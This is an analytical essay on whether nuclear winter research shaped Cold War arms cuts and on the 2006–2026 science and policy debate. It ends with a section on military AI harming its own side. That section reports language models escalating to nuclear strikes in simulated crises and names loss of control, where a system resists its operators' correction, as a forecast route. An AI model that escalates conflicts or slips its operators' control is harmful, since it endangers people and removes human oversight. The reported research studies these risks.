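In the paper that Sovietologist quoted, Robock and his co-authors wrote that warhead numbers began to drop steeply five years before the Soviet Union ended, and that its end did not change the slope. The American figures contradict this, because the steep part of the American decline began as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Von Hippel attributes the start of that decline mainly to Bush and Gorbachev each withdrawing most of their short-range nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1991, without waiting for a treaty.

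Bush made the sharpest reduction in the American arsenal when he did because he worried that the disintegrating Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads. He removed more than 3,000 artillery shells, short-range missiles and bombs from the territory of NATO allies, and Gorbachev took nuclear weapons away from the Soviet ground forces in return.

However, governments take years to dismantle warheads they have decided to give up, so the decisions came earlier than the table suggests. The Soviet Union made its important decisions between late 1985 and 1987. The research could have influenced them, but their timing fits Gorbachev's arrival in office much more closely.

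Robock and colleagues also reason that the Soviet collapse in 1991 cannot have caused the reductions, because the arms race was already over by then. This rules out one rival explanation for the INF Treaty, but none of those based on causes already present in 1985 and 1986.

### What the treaties limited

The INF Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 2,611 of them by von Hippel's 2013 count. Even with three warheads on each Soviet SS-20, these missiles carried well under a tenth of the world's nuclear weapons. The treaty required both sides to destroy the missiles but let them keep the nuclear explosives, so it changed almost nothing about the damage a nuclear war could do to the climate. The missiles stood out because they could reach their targets within minutes, which frightened both Western Europeans and the Kremlin.

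START limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads by 2001, down from about 12,000 in the United States and 10,000 in the Soviet Union in 1985. This was a combined cut of about 45 per cent, while Sagan had wanted more than 90 per cent. The combined limit of 12,000 was still six times the top of Sagan's range for the nuclear winter threshold, which was 500 to 2,000 warheads. Either country could have exceeded the threshold alone.

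Negotiators who accepted the research but were unable to get such a deep cut could still have tried to limit the warheads available for use against cities, which produce most of the smoke. START's negotiators focused instead on first strikes. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the Americans concentrated on the heavy Soviet land-based missiles that threatened American silos, and left the most advanced American weapons relatively unrestricted. This approach suited Washington because, by an American estimate from 1980, the Soviet Union kept 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while half of the American ones were on submarines. The treaty therefore put its tightest limits on weapons meant for attacking silos, where there was little to burn.

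The aims of both treaties were older than the research. Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up medium-range missiles in Europe, in November 1981. In May 1982 he called for equal limits on strategic warheads at least a third below existing levels. A Soviet leader agreed to these aims only after 1985.

The treaties' terms are strong evidence against the idea that governments used the science to decide how many weapons were safe to keep. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the science made leaders more willing to cut their arsenals. Leaders seldom get exactly the treaty they want, and one who is frightened of nuclear war may take whatever reduction the other side will accept.

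### What leaders said in private

The best records of Soviet discussions are the notes that Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, took at Politburo meetings. They include several reasons for disarmament.

In March 1986 Gorbachev suggested that the Soviet Union should "just stop being afraid" of Reagan's missile defence programme, because American arms makers were counting on that fear to exhaust the country. While preparing for Reykjavik he warned that a new round of the arms race would overstrain the economy and that the Soviet Union would lose it, "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". In February 1987 he proposed negotiating on medium-range missiles separately from missile defence, the concession that made the INF Treaty possible. He called it "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

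None of the passages that Zubok and Wittner quote from these meetings mentions smoke, cold or harvests. The American officials Wittner interviewed talked about Congress, allies and elections.

The absence of nuclear winter from these records is limited evidence that it had no influence. Chernyaev wrote down what struck him, and historians have published only a small part of his notes. People in meetings also tend to argue about what is in dispute, and according to Zubok, the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. Gorbachev needed to persuade his colleagues to give up missiles, and arguments about money and propaganda suited that purpose better than a climate model that supported what they already believed. A belief he had formed in 1984 might have shaped his later decisions without appearing in the minutes of 1986.

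Neither kind of evidence should change anyone's estimate much, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a historian starts at even odds on whether the research influenced Gorbachev. If it did, there might be an 80 per cent chance that he would tell an environmental journalist so fifteen years later. If it did not, there might still be a 40 per cent chance that he would say it, because it was a good answer to the question. His saying it then doubles the odds, raising the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. Now suppose the published notes would mention nuclear winter 30 per cent of the time if it had mattered and 5 per cent of the time if it had not. Finding no mention multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers the probability to 60 per cent. Other guesses would give other results, but only extreme ones would bring the probability close to 0 or 100 per cent.

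Soviet scientists did influence Gorbachev, but the evidence for this is much better on subjects other than nuclear winter. Velikhov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev persuaded him that the Soviet Union could defeat missile defences with cheap countermeasures and did not need to copy them. In July 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to set up earthquake sensors beside the Soviet nuclear test site, so that outsiders could check that testing had stopped. When several members of the Politburo objected, he told Gorbachev that the Americans had already arrived. Von Hippel, who took part in some of this work, describes these events in detail. He also mentions nuclear winter in the same article, but does not attribute any decision to it.

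### The other causes

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, three months after Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. The accident may well explain why he became so impatient to act on that proposal. The government had to mobilise troops and resettle people on a scale that reminded officials of the Second World War. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Zubok thinks it made disarmament a moral imperative for Soviet leaders for the first time, and it led them to allow serious public debate about nuclear dangers.

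Chernobyl was a more concrete warning than nuclear winter because it had actually happened, on Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders had to deal with it week after week. It could also have made nuclear winter more believable, since an official who had read a forecast of invisible, spreading harm might take it more seriously after seeing such harm.

The Politburo notes clearly show economic strain. Gorbachev wanted to raise living standards but could not do so while matching the United States weapon for weapon. Zubok still considers this less important than Gorbachev's drive for reform, because the budget did not come under serious pressure until the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. The effect of missile defence is harder to judge, because it worried Gorbachev throughout 1986 and gave him a reason to want an agreement, but also blocked one at Reykjavik. Soviet leaders were not helpless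 against it, since their designers expected countermeasures to cost about a tenth as much as the American programme.

Protest has the best documented effect on American policy. Wittner shows that the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which wanted both sides to stop building nuclear weapons, alarmed the White House enough that it sent officials around the country to argue against a freeze. The zero option was partly an attempt to calm European demonstrators, and some of its supporters expected Moscow to reject it. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and demanded arms talks in return. When Gorbachev accepted the zero option in 1987, the Reagan administration could no longer back away from its own proposal.

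Nuclear winter could have influenced the reductions through this movement, by frightening voters who then put pressure on their governments. Some of that probably happened, but the White House's campaign against the Freeze ran from the spring of 1982 to the spring of 1983, before Sagan announced the nuclear winter findings. The Soviet analyst Aleksei Arbatov described the change of mood in an interview for WGBH's 1989 television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He listed several new ideas of the decade, mentioning nuclear winter after the doctors' finding that medicine would be helpless in a nuclear war.

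The dates alone cannot show whether nuclear winter research or the war scare of 1983 made Reagan more conciliatory. That autumn Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, and some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise in November was cover for a real attack. On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave an unusually conciliatory speech in which he said he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". The speech came about two months after the exercise and eleven weeks after Sagan's conference. Wittner gives a third explanation that also fits the dates, the demonstrations against the new missiles in Europe.

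Reagan expressed his dislike of nuclear weapons before the nuclear winter research existed, and the research gave him another way to express it. In April 1982, he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

### Gorbachev and his generals

Even if the research influenced Gorbachev, it does not seem to have changed how much Soviet officers valued their weapons. After Reykjavik, Akhromeyev presented a new military doctrine to the General Staff's academy that would justify deep cuts in Soviet forces in Europe. Zubok reports that it met with shock and muffled "cries of treason". In April 1987 Gorbachev agreed to scrap the SS-23, a new missile that fell outside the treaty because its tested range was only 450 kilometres. Senior officers were appalled and claimed that Shevardnadze had misled Gorbachev about their views.

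Gorbachev overcame this resistance with his power over appointments. On 28 May 1987 a young German, Mathias Rust, landed a small aeroplane on Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to force out the defence minister. More than 150 officers stood trial. By the end of 1988 Gorbachev had replaced the whole top level of the ministry and the General Staff. If officers had come to see the missiles as useless or suicidal, he would have had less need to replace them.

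Gorbachev was careful about what he told the armed forces. After Reykjavik he warned the Politburo against letting "pacifist sentiments" spread among them, and said the Soviet Union must ensure that its retaliation remained inevitable. Yet in 1994 he told Smirnov that during a simulated attack he had refused to press the button "even for training purposes". He could have been reluctant and still insisted on retaliation, since admitting his reluctance would have made the threat less credible.

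American intelligence analysts predicted in 1984 that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet weapons policy. Nothing that happened by 1991 disproves this. In 2026, von Hippel credited the reductions to Gorbachev, the protesters and Reagan, and left out nuclear winter. He concluded that arms control "cannot be left to the professional militaries".

### What record would settle it

The most useful document would be a dated copy of the "report on 'nuclear winter'" that Gorbachev told Smirnov he knew, with Gorbachev's comments in the margin. Velikhov's briefing papers would be nearly as useful. Either could show what Gorbachev had learned by 1985 and whether he took it seriously, which would nearly settle the weak claim.

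To connect the research with a decision, historians would need to see a policy change in response to it. The drafts of the January 1986 plan are the obvious place to look. If Gorbachev approved the plan with a note about the climate, that would show the research had some part in the decision, even if Kornienko and Akhromeyev proposed abolition for the strategic reasons that Zubok describes. An instruction to the General Staff to work out how many warheads the two countries could fire without ruining the harvest would be stronger evidence. The American equivalent would be minutes in which Reagan used nuclear winter to overrule advisers who wanted smaller cuts.

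The strong claim is that the arms race would have continued without the research, and none of this evidence is enough to support it. The closest thing to proof would be a record showing that Gorbachev hesitated over the INF Treaty despite Chernobyl, foreign opinion and the cost of the arms race, and stopped hesitating only when someone reminded him of nuclear winter.

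## New studies and unchanged nuclear policy, 2006 to 2026

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. It resumed in 2006, when several scientists who had worked on it in the 1980s began to study how a war between India and Pakistan would affect the climate. Twenty years later, most specialists agree that several million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth for years, but they still disagree about whether burning cities would put that much soot there. No nuclear-armed state appears to have changed its war plans because of the research.

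### The science in late 2026

Congress ordered a new review in 2021, which led to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee first used classified information to examine estimates of what nuclear fires would emit, then reviewed the open literature. It described four wars for other scientists to model, with warhead counts of 2,000, 400, 150 and 1, and assumed that countries would fire about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The largest war is at the top of Sagan's old range for the nuclear winter threshold. The committee left out radioactive fallout, ran no models of its own and did not predict the outcome of any particular war.

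The committee considered the climate simulations relatively robust but had much less confidence in forecasts of how cities would burn, which targets commanders would choose and how societies would cope. It warned that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next. It wanted several teams to simulate the same wars with different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

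*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) concluded that scientists no longer need to ask whether a nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, only how to model them better. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) described the committee's report as more cautious, saying that the committee mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. Ross's description is closer to the committee's summary. The committee accepted that soot would cool the Earth if enough of it reached the stratosphere, which few critics had disputed.

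The United Nations is preparing a broader review, its first since 1988. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 to study fallout, public health, farming and the world economy as well as the climate. The panel first met in September 2025. The Japan Times reported that it would meet every three months and finish by autumn 2027. In the speech *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, UN disarmament chief Nakamitsu (2026) promised unbiased information but also said the world must explain why fighting a nuclear war would be "an exercise in futility and self-destruction". Governments that dislike the panel's findings may cite that remark as evidence that the UN had prejudged the answer.

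Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, compared a hypothetical Indian-Pakistani war that released 5 teragrams of soot with an American-Russian war that released 16. The smaller war destroyed about 12 per cent of the world's ozone, roughly as much as the larger one. Le Page (2026), in the New Scientist article *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, explained that air rises more strongly in the tropics, so it carries smoke higher and spreads it further. Ultraviolet radiation could increase by up to 30 per cent even in tropical countries.

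But 16 teragrams of soot is about a tenth of what earlier studies assumed for a full American-Russian war. The team also released the soot roughly 9 to 14 kilometres up, so its result does not show whether city fires would lift soot that high.

A war in Europe could affect its participants more directly. Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, simulated nuclear explosions near the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, but parts of Russia cooled by 5°C and parts of the United States by 4°C. Rain and snow over mid-latitude farmland fell by about 40 per cent. According to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, the disruption would last about six years. If these results are right, a Russian government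 that used nuclear weapons in Ukraine could damage its own harvests even if nobody retaliated.

In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) found some warming of the land in their simulations. They also pointed out that scientists had simulated the climate after a nuclear war with only a few models. Their result is a reason to be careful when predicting the effects of small wars, where the effect of the soot is weakest.

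Two publications from the autumn of 2026 deal with consequences and policy more than physics. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that even a limited war could bring down food, water, power and financial systems far from the explosions. Ritchie wants governments to prepare for such failures as well as to prevent nuclear war. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, produced the collection *The Effects of a Nuclear War* after a workshop in Stockholm that focused particularly on the Nordic countries. Its editors want the new science to reach the officials who make nuclear policy.

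### Why the predicted cooling now lasts for years

In models from the 1980s, sunlight heated black smoke and lifted it above the rain, but the models did not extend high enough or run long enough to show where the smoke ended up. Newer models cover the whole stratosphere and simulate a decade or more. In these simulations, the soot keeps absorbing sunlight and warming the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher. Zhuo and colleagues found that the soot heated parts of the stratosphere by more than 50°C and reached the mesosphere, the layer above.

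Soot at that height takes years to come down. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated an e-folding time of 8.7 years, meaning that the amount of soot falls to 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its starting value in that time. Earlier studies had given 4 to 6.5 years. If T is the e-folding time, the share left after t years is

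e^(−t/T)

After five years, about 56 per cent of the soot remains if its e-folding time (the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its initial amount) is 8.7 years, and 29 per cent if it is 4 years. In the 1980s simulations, where the smoke lasted for about a year, less than 1 per cent would have remained.

This is why a few teragrams of soot now seem dangerous. Five teragrams spread over the globe is only a hundredth of a gram above each square metre. With the 1990 absorption figure for pure soot, that gives an optical depth of 0.07. After correction for slanting sunlight, the layer blocks about 11 per cent of the light. People would hardly notice a week of this dimming. But if it continues for years, the oceans also cool and can no longer limit the cooling on land as they did in the shorter winters of the older models.

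Most of the studies came from a group based at Rutgers University and the University of Colorado, and its scientists shared many assumptions about smoke. Robock's 2007 papers started the series. In 2019, Toon, Bardeen and colleagues updated the India-Pakistan war scenario for larger arsenals. That year Joshua Coupe and colleagues also simulated a war between the United States and Russia, and in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how six wars would affect food.

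| Study | War | Soot (teragrams) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock, 2007 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | Global cooling of a little over 1°C |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | The same | 5 | Soot with an e-folding time of 8.7 years |
| Toon and colleagues, 2019 | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 16 to 36 | Global cooling of 2 to 5°C; 15 to 30 per cent less rain and snow |
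| Coupe, 2019 | United States and Russia | 150 | Summer frost over much of the northern hemisphere |
| Xia, 2022 | Five Indian-Pakistani wars and one American-Russian war | 5 to 150 | From about 250 million to more than 5 billion people without food |

Coupe's team repeated a 2007 simulation with a more detailed model. Soot left the air sooner in the new model, but the cooling in the first few years was greater. The agreement between the two models makes it more likely that 150 teragrams of soot would cause a severe winter. Both simulations started with that amount already high in the atmosphere, so they do not show that a war would produce it. Xia's team associated 150 teragrams with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, more than twice as many as in the National Academies' largest war scenario.

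The famine figures also depend on the size of the war. Vega (2023), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people. That figure assumes 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each and 37 teragrams of soot. In Xia's 5-teragram case, the number without food was about 255 million. Robock and colleagues cite an estimate that even this smaller war would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 per cent in the first year, more than any recorded natural crop failure.

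All these figures depend on what people do. The largest estimates assume that international trade stops, so countries that import food starve first. The calculations also leave out the loss of fertiliser, fuel, transport and public order, as well as the effects of fallout and ultraviolet light. Robock and colleagues therefore think the estimates are probably too low. Survivors might do better than estimated by planting hardier crops or sharing food, but nobody has good evidence of how they would behave.

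### The dispute with Los Alamos

Researchers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons, challenged the regional-war studies in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018). They used Robock's war of 100 small weapons, but simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of its smoke instead of assuming that the soot reached the upper atmosphere. They then passed the results to a climate model. In their simulation, only about 0.2 teragrams of soot, out of roughly 3 teragrams, reached the stratosphere, and the effect on the climate was negligible.

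Robock's group and the Los Alamos group differ by less than a factor of two on how much soot the fires would make. They disagree far more about how much of it would rise. Robock's group started with all 5 teragrams high in the atmosphere, while the Los Alamos group found that about 6 per cent of its soot got that far. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traced the disagreement to how each group treated the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow the explosion.

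Robock and two colleagues argued in 2019 that Los Alamos had modelled a wind-driven fire rather than a firestorm. A firestorm concentrates its heat in a single tall column. When wind drives a fire from street to street, the heat spreads over more time and ground, and the smoke stays lower. They said the simulated district contained too little fuel, the wind was too strong and the simulation stopped too early, after 40 minutes. The simulation also had no moisture. When water vapour in a smoke plume condenses into cloud, it releases heat that pushes the plume higher.

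In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team pointed out that its surface wind, 2.4 metres per second, was weak enough for a firestorm to form. The team also ran new simulations with several times as much fuel per square metre as TTAPS had assumed for city centres. These fires produced about 24 teragrams of soot and put 1.5 teragrams into the stratosphere, still only about 6 per cent. But the team agreed that the heat from condensing moisture needed more study.

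Moisture is therefore the most important factor in the remaining dispute. Its effect could go either way, because a taller cloud lifts more soot but may also rain more of it out. The National Academies called removal by rain a major unknown and found that most models of rising smoke could not represent clouds and rain properly. Until they can, the Los Alamos result does not rule out nuclear winter, and the Rutgers result still depends on an assumption about how high the soot rises.

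In August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia put about 0.3 teragrams of smoke into the lower stratosphere, and over the next two months sunlight lifted it from about 12 kilometres to 23. This showed that smoke can keep rising as it absorbs sunlight once it gets high enough, a point the Kuwait oil fires had left open. However, these were forest fires, and they do not show how often smoke from a burning city would get high enough for this to happen.

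Ross thinks the two sides divide largely by employer. University scientists find severe effects, while the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a strong nuclear posture, find mild ones and do not collaborate with their critics. The pattern is real, but a study from Livermore, which also designs nuclear weapons, is an important exception. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) examined the same war and found that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, which is shorter than the 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations but far from negligible. Wagman's team listed the amount of fuel in cities among its main uncertainties, as the Rutgers group does.

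### Self-assured destruction and winter-safe deterrence

In 2012 Robock and Toon revived Sagan's argument that even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker, and concluded that a threat to strike first should not be believable. They called this outcome "self-assured destruction", a play on mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Like Sagan's version, the argument is weakest against an attack on missile silos alone, and the United States still keeps 400 missiles in silos across the northern plains.

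Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, raised a different worry with the National Academies committee in September 2023. He said that the research had consequences for national security because the United States was open-minded and "science-driven" but other nations were not, which implied that the research might deter only the Americans. Ross replied that Gorbachev had taken nuclear winter more seriously than Reagan's government did, and that China had voted for the UN study while the United States abstained. Neither example proves much, because the evidence about Gorbachev's decisions is thin and voting for a study did not commit China to changing its nuclear policy.

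Vega argued that if there is a "soft cap" on how many warheads can explode before famine spreads, extra warheads add little to a country's power, and retaliating after a large attack would starve more of the country's own survivors. Vega wanted governments to weigh the loss of food before retaliating, and accepted that this might weaken the threat of retaliation.

In 2015 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed "winter-safe deterrence", which was meant to deter attacks without risking nuclear winter. The world would keep only about 50 nuclear weapons, and countries would otherwise rely on other means of retaliation. He considered several substitutes, including biological weapons that do not spread from person to person. These would be easier to control than contagious germs, but they would still break the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Scouras and colleagues also object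 that most of the legal substitutes, such as cyberattacks, are not frightening enough to deter a nuclear attack. They see more promise in non-nuclear responses to the smallest nuclear attacks, where a combination of economic, diplomatic and conventional military measures might be enough.

### Does knowing about nuclear winter change minds?

In 2023 Paul Ingram, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tested whether learning about nuclear winter makes people less willing to retaliate. He surveyed 3,000 people online, half in Britain and half in the United States. Few had heard much about nuclear winter. Half the participants saw graphics that summarised recent research on it. Everyone then read invented news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said how Western governments should respond.

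Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower among the Americans who had seen the graphics than among those who had not, and 13 per cent lower among the British. Fewer than one in five people supported retaliation, so these relative differences amount to only about three percentage points. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of that size in one country, but the similar results in both countries make the finding somewhat more convincing.

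The experiment also measured opinions about a hypothetical attack within minutes of the lesson, and neither government had promised to defend the attacked country with nuclear weapons. The participants were members of the public rather than war planners. If officials reacted the same way, the result would support Gertler's 1985 objection.

### What nuclear-armed states say and do

Vega found no mention of climate or the environment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, although the National Defense Strategy published with it described climate change as a major security problem. According to the review, one purpose of nuclear weapons is to achieve American objectives "if deterrence fails". Malhotra and Jaworek observe that American and allied policies do not address how the global effects of nuclear war might make those objectives impossible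 to achieve.

Robock and colleagues quote a 2024 National Academies study of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the successor to the Defense Nuclear Agency. The study found that the agency's models covered "prompt military effects", mainly blast and some fallout, but left out broader and longer-term effects. Planners who use those models cannot compare the smoke from different attacks, and the auditors found much the same in 1986.

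Other nuclear-armed states publish less, but they had to vote on the UN panel. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that 144 countries supported it in committee on 1 November 2024. Only France, Russia and Britain voted against it. China voted in favour, while India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States abstained. Opposing a study suggests that a government expects inconvenient findings, but it does not show whether the government thinks they would be true.

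The world had about 12,000 nuclear weapons in 2026, over 80 per cent fewer than at the peak in the 1980s. Most of that reduction happened before the new research began, and the trend has since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In May, a third consecutive review conference for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without agreement. Ross writes that essentially every nuclear-armed state is modernising or expanding its arsenal. The United States plans to keep its new silo-based Sentinel missile in service until about 2075.

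The research has had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons, which would suffer from the smoke and had no weapons to give up. According to Ross, the danger to the climate was an important reason for supporting the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Robock and colleagues put the number of countries that have joined the treaty at 100, none of them nuclear-armed.

### Why officials lost interest

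In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, Scouras, Ice and Proper attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem unlikely. They also blame scientific uncertainty, the mixing of science with politics and the lack of practical remedies. Sagan's remedy required every major nuclear power to accept enormous cuts. In their earlier essay, they write that some government scientists were embarrassed at having missed the effect, and that their embarrassment turned into resentment and then scepticism. Many leaders believe that other scientists debunked nuclear winter in the late 1980s.

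These reasons explain neglect better than they explain a policy of ignoring the subject. Scouras and colleagues give two other reasons for such a policy. One is that no country can prevent nuclear winter alone, because its enemy's weapons could still cause one. This is true, but a country could make the winter milder. Going by the 1990 simulations, halving the smoke from a large war would reduce the cooling by about a third, which could save many people on both sides.

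The other reason, which Scouras and colleagues call "largely unspoken", is that the side that fears nuclear winter more is at a disadvantage. Some strategists have said this openly. According to Robock and colleagues, strategists at a National Academies meeting in May 2023 argued that too much attention to humanitarian effects might signal that the United States would not use its weapons. On this view, learning more about the smoke could be harmful if an adversary noticed. Secret research would avoid much of that problem, but it would not help if the aim is to make the adversary fear nuclear winter too.

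Scouras and colleagues think the United States should reconsider, because deterrence might fail. They recommend sustained research and a fresh look at what nuclear winter means for policy. They also list possible precautions, including avoiding flammable targets, storing food and developing crops that tolerate cold and dim light. Most of these would not require giving up any warheads. Even the research has barely begun. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon that October, no federal agency had set up a programme for the work the National Academies had recommended sixteen months earlier.

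## Evidence that military AI could harm its user, 2003 to 2026

Nobody has ever seen a nuclear winter, so officials in the 1980s had only forecasts to judge. The evidence that military AI could harm its user also comes from combat and laboratory tests, but the worst outcomes are still forecasts. The harm could come about in four main ways.

| Route | How the owner suffers | Evidence by late 2026 |
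|---|---|---|
| Attacks on friendly forces | The system mistakes its own side for the enemy | Observed in combat |
| Unwanted escalation | The system, or an official who follows its advice, makes a conflict larger than the owner wanted | Seen only in simulated crises |
| Capture or manipulation | An enemy takes over the system or deceives it | Capture observed with a drone; deception of AI seen in tests |
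| Loss of control | The system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it | Forecast, though some of the behaviour that might lead to it appears in tests |

Escalation harms the user mainly through the enemy's response, and capture requires an enemy. Friendly fire doesn't require one, but the known cases have killed only a few people at a time. Loss of control could gravely harm a user whom nobody had attacked. Even then, the weapon would be self-destructive in the strict sense only if using it were likely to cause loss of control.

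### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The best documented case involves software far simpler than modern AI. Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses a computer to track objects on radar and classify them as friendly or hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

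The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes. The transponders that friendly aircraft use to answer coded radio queries "performed very poorly", as they had in many training exercises. Patriot units also received little information from other radars. The system worked largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

That design suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But because there were so few enemy missiles, friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets that the board describes Patriot firing at.

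The first shooting happened even though people were in charge. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The crew members believed that a missile was coming at them because the system had indicated one. People also made such mistakes without the software. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, though nobody was hurt.

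The board still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", since none of the nine missiles did any damage. It recommended better transponders, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for the operators, and it wanted to keep Patriot strong while a successor was in development. The U.S. Army said it regretted the deaths and had already improved the hardware, software and tactics. The board and the Army both treated the shootings as an engineering and training problem, as McNamara's Pentagon had treated the danger of unauthorised nuclear use.

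### Language models in simulated crises

No government is publicly known to have gone further in a crisis than it wanted because of an AI system's advice. The evidence for this danger comes from games played by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary nation for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

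All five models escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. Two of the four models with safety training never launched a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up at most 0.21 per cent of the other two models' actions. For a version of GPT-4 without that training, the figure was about 7 per cent. That version once generated the words "We have it! Let's use it" to explain a nuclear attack.

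Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argued that such results are due more to careless use than to the models. They repeated the peaceful version of the game with one small model, using the same escalation scale. Making the model's choices less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to consider ways to calm the crisis before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But the imaginary nations still escalated somewhat, and the results may not hold for other models or for users who want a tougher answer.

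In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested much stronger models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other and copies of themselves as leaders of two rival nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match them. Both sides moved at once. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

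Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and that 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Each model used tactical weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. Full strategic war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme but lesser step, and the accident rule turned it into total war.

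Opponents reduced their own level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of those without one, so a tester who ran only games without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

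The 95 per cent figure is less at odds with the low rates from 2024 than it seems, because one is a share of games and the other a share of actions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made some 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 1 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 27 per cent of games would include at least one:

1 − 0.99^31 ≈ 0.27

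At 10 per cent per decision, the figure would be 96 per cent. A model that rarely recommends a strike could therefore still recommend one during a long crisis if officials asked it often enough.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single questions instead of having them play a game. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models advised a real nuclear-armed country, with options from no escalation to nuclear use. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

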